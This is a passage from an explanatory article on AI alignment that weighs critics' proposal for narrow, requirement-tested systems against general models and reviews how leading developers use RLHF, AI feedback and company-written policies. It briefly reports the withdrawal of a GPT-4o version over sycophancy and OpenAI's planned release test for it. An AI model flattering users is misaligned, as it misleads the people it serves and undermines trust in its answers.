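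In the short term, the critics propose restricting the use of current systems wherever nobody can guarantee the crucial safety requirements. In the longer term, they want the field to stop building and relying on large general-purpose models and to prioritize smaller ones with limited purposes. For a detergent company's laundry assistant, engineers could list the fabrics, stains and products it must handle, test the combinations and have it decline other questions. The people affected could also help decide the requirements. This partly answers the demand for a definition of alignment, because the critics can ask whether a system meets the requirements for its use instead of whether a model is aligned.

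People value general assistants for handling requests that no one anticipated, and the proposed narrow systems would leave many of those requests unanswered. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues offer no experiment comparing the safety of the two approaches, and their preference for small models does not follow from system safety alone. A company could also restrict a general model to one use and test it against requirements for that use, as in Bista's example of the network assistant. This would keep much of the benefit of clear requirements, although engineers would still understand the model less well than simpler software.

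### What developers do in practice

Leading developers have kept RLHF while adding to it. Caputo reports that the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use RLHF or its descendants, and calls these methods the front line for getting AI to act in accordance with human values. Researchers at leading developers have also recognised that human feedback will not be enough for more capable systems, which is one reason for the work on AI feedback. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI planned remedies including a release test for sycophancy, a safeguard outside the training objective.

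Developers have moved more slowly on who decides what the training should aim at. According to Caputo, companies still train their models on policies they write themselves. Anthropic's staff, for example, wrote the constitution for its Claude models, though they drew on outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run projects to collect the public's views on how their models should behave, but according to Caputo, neither had fully incorporated the results into its models. Caputo's sources for these projects date from 2023 and 2024.
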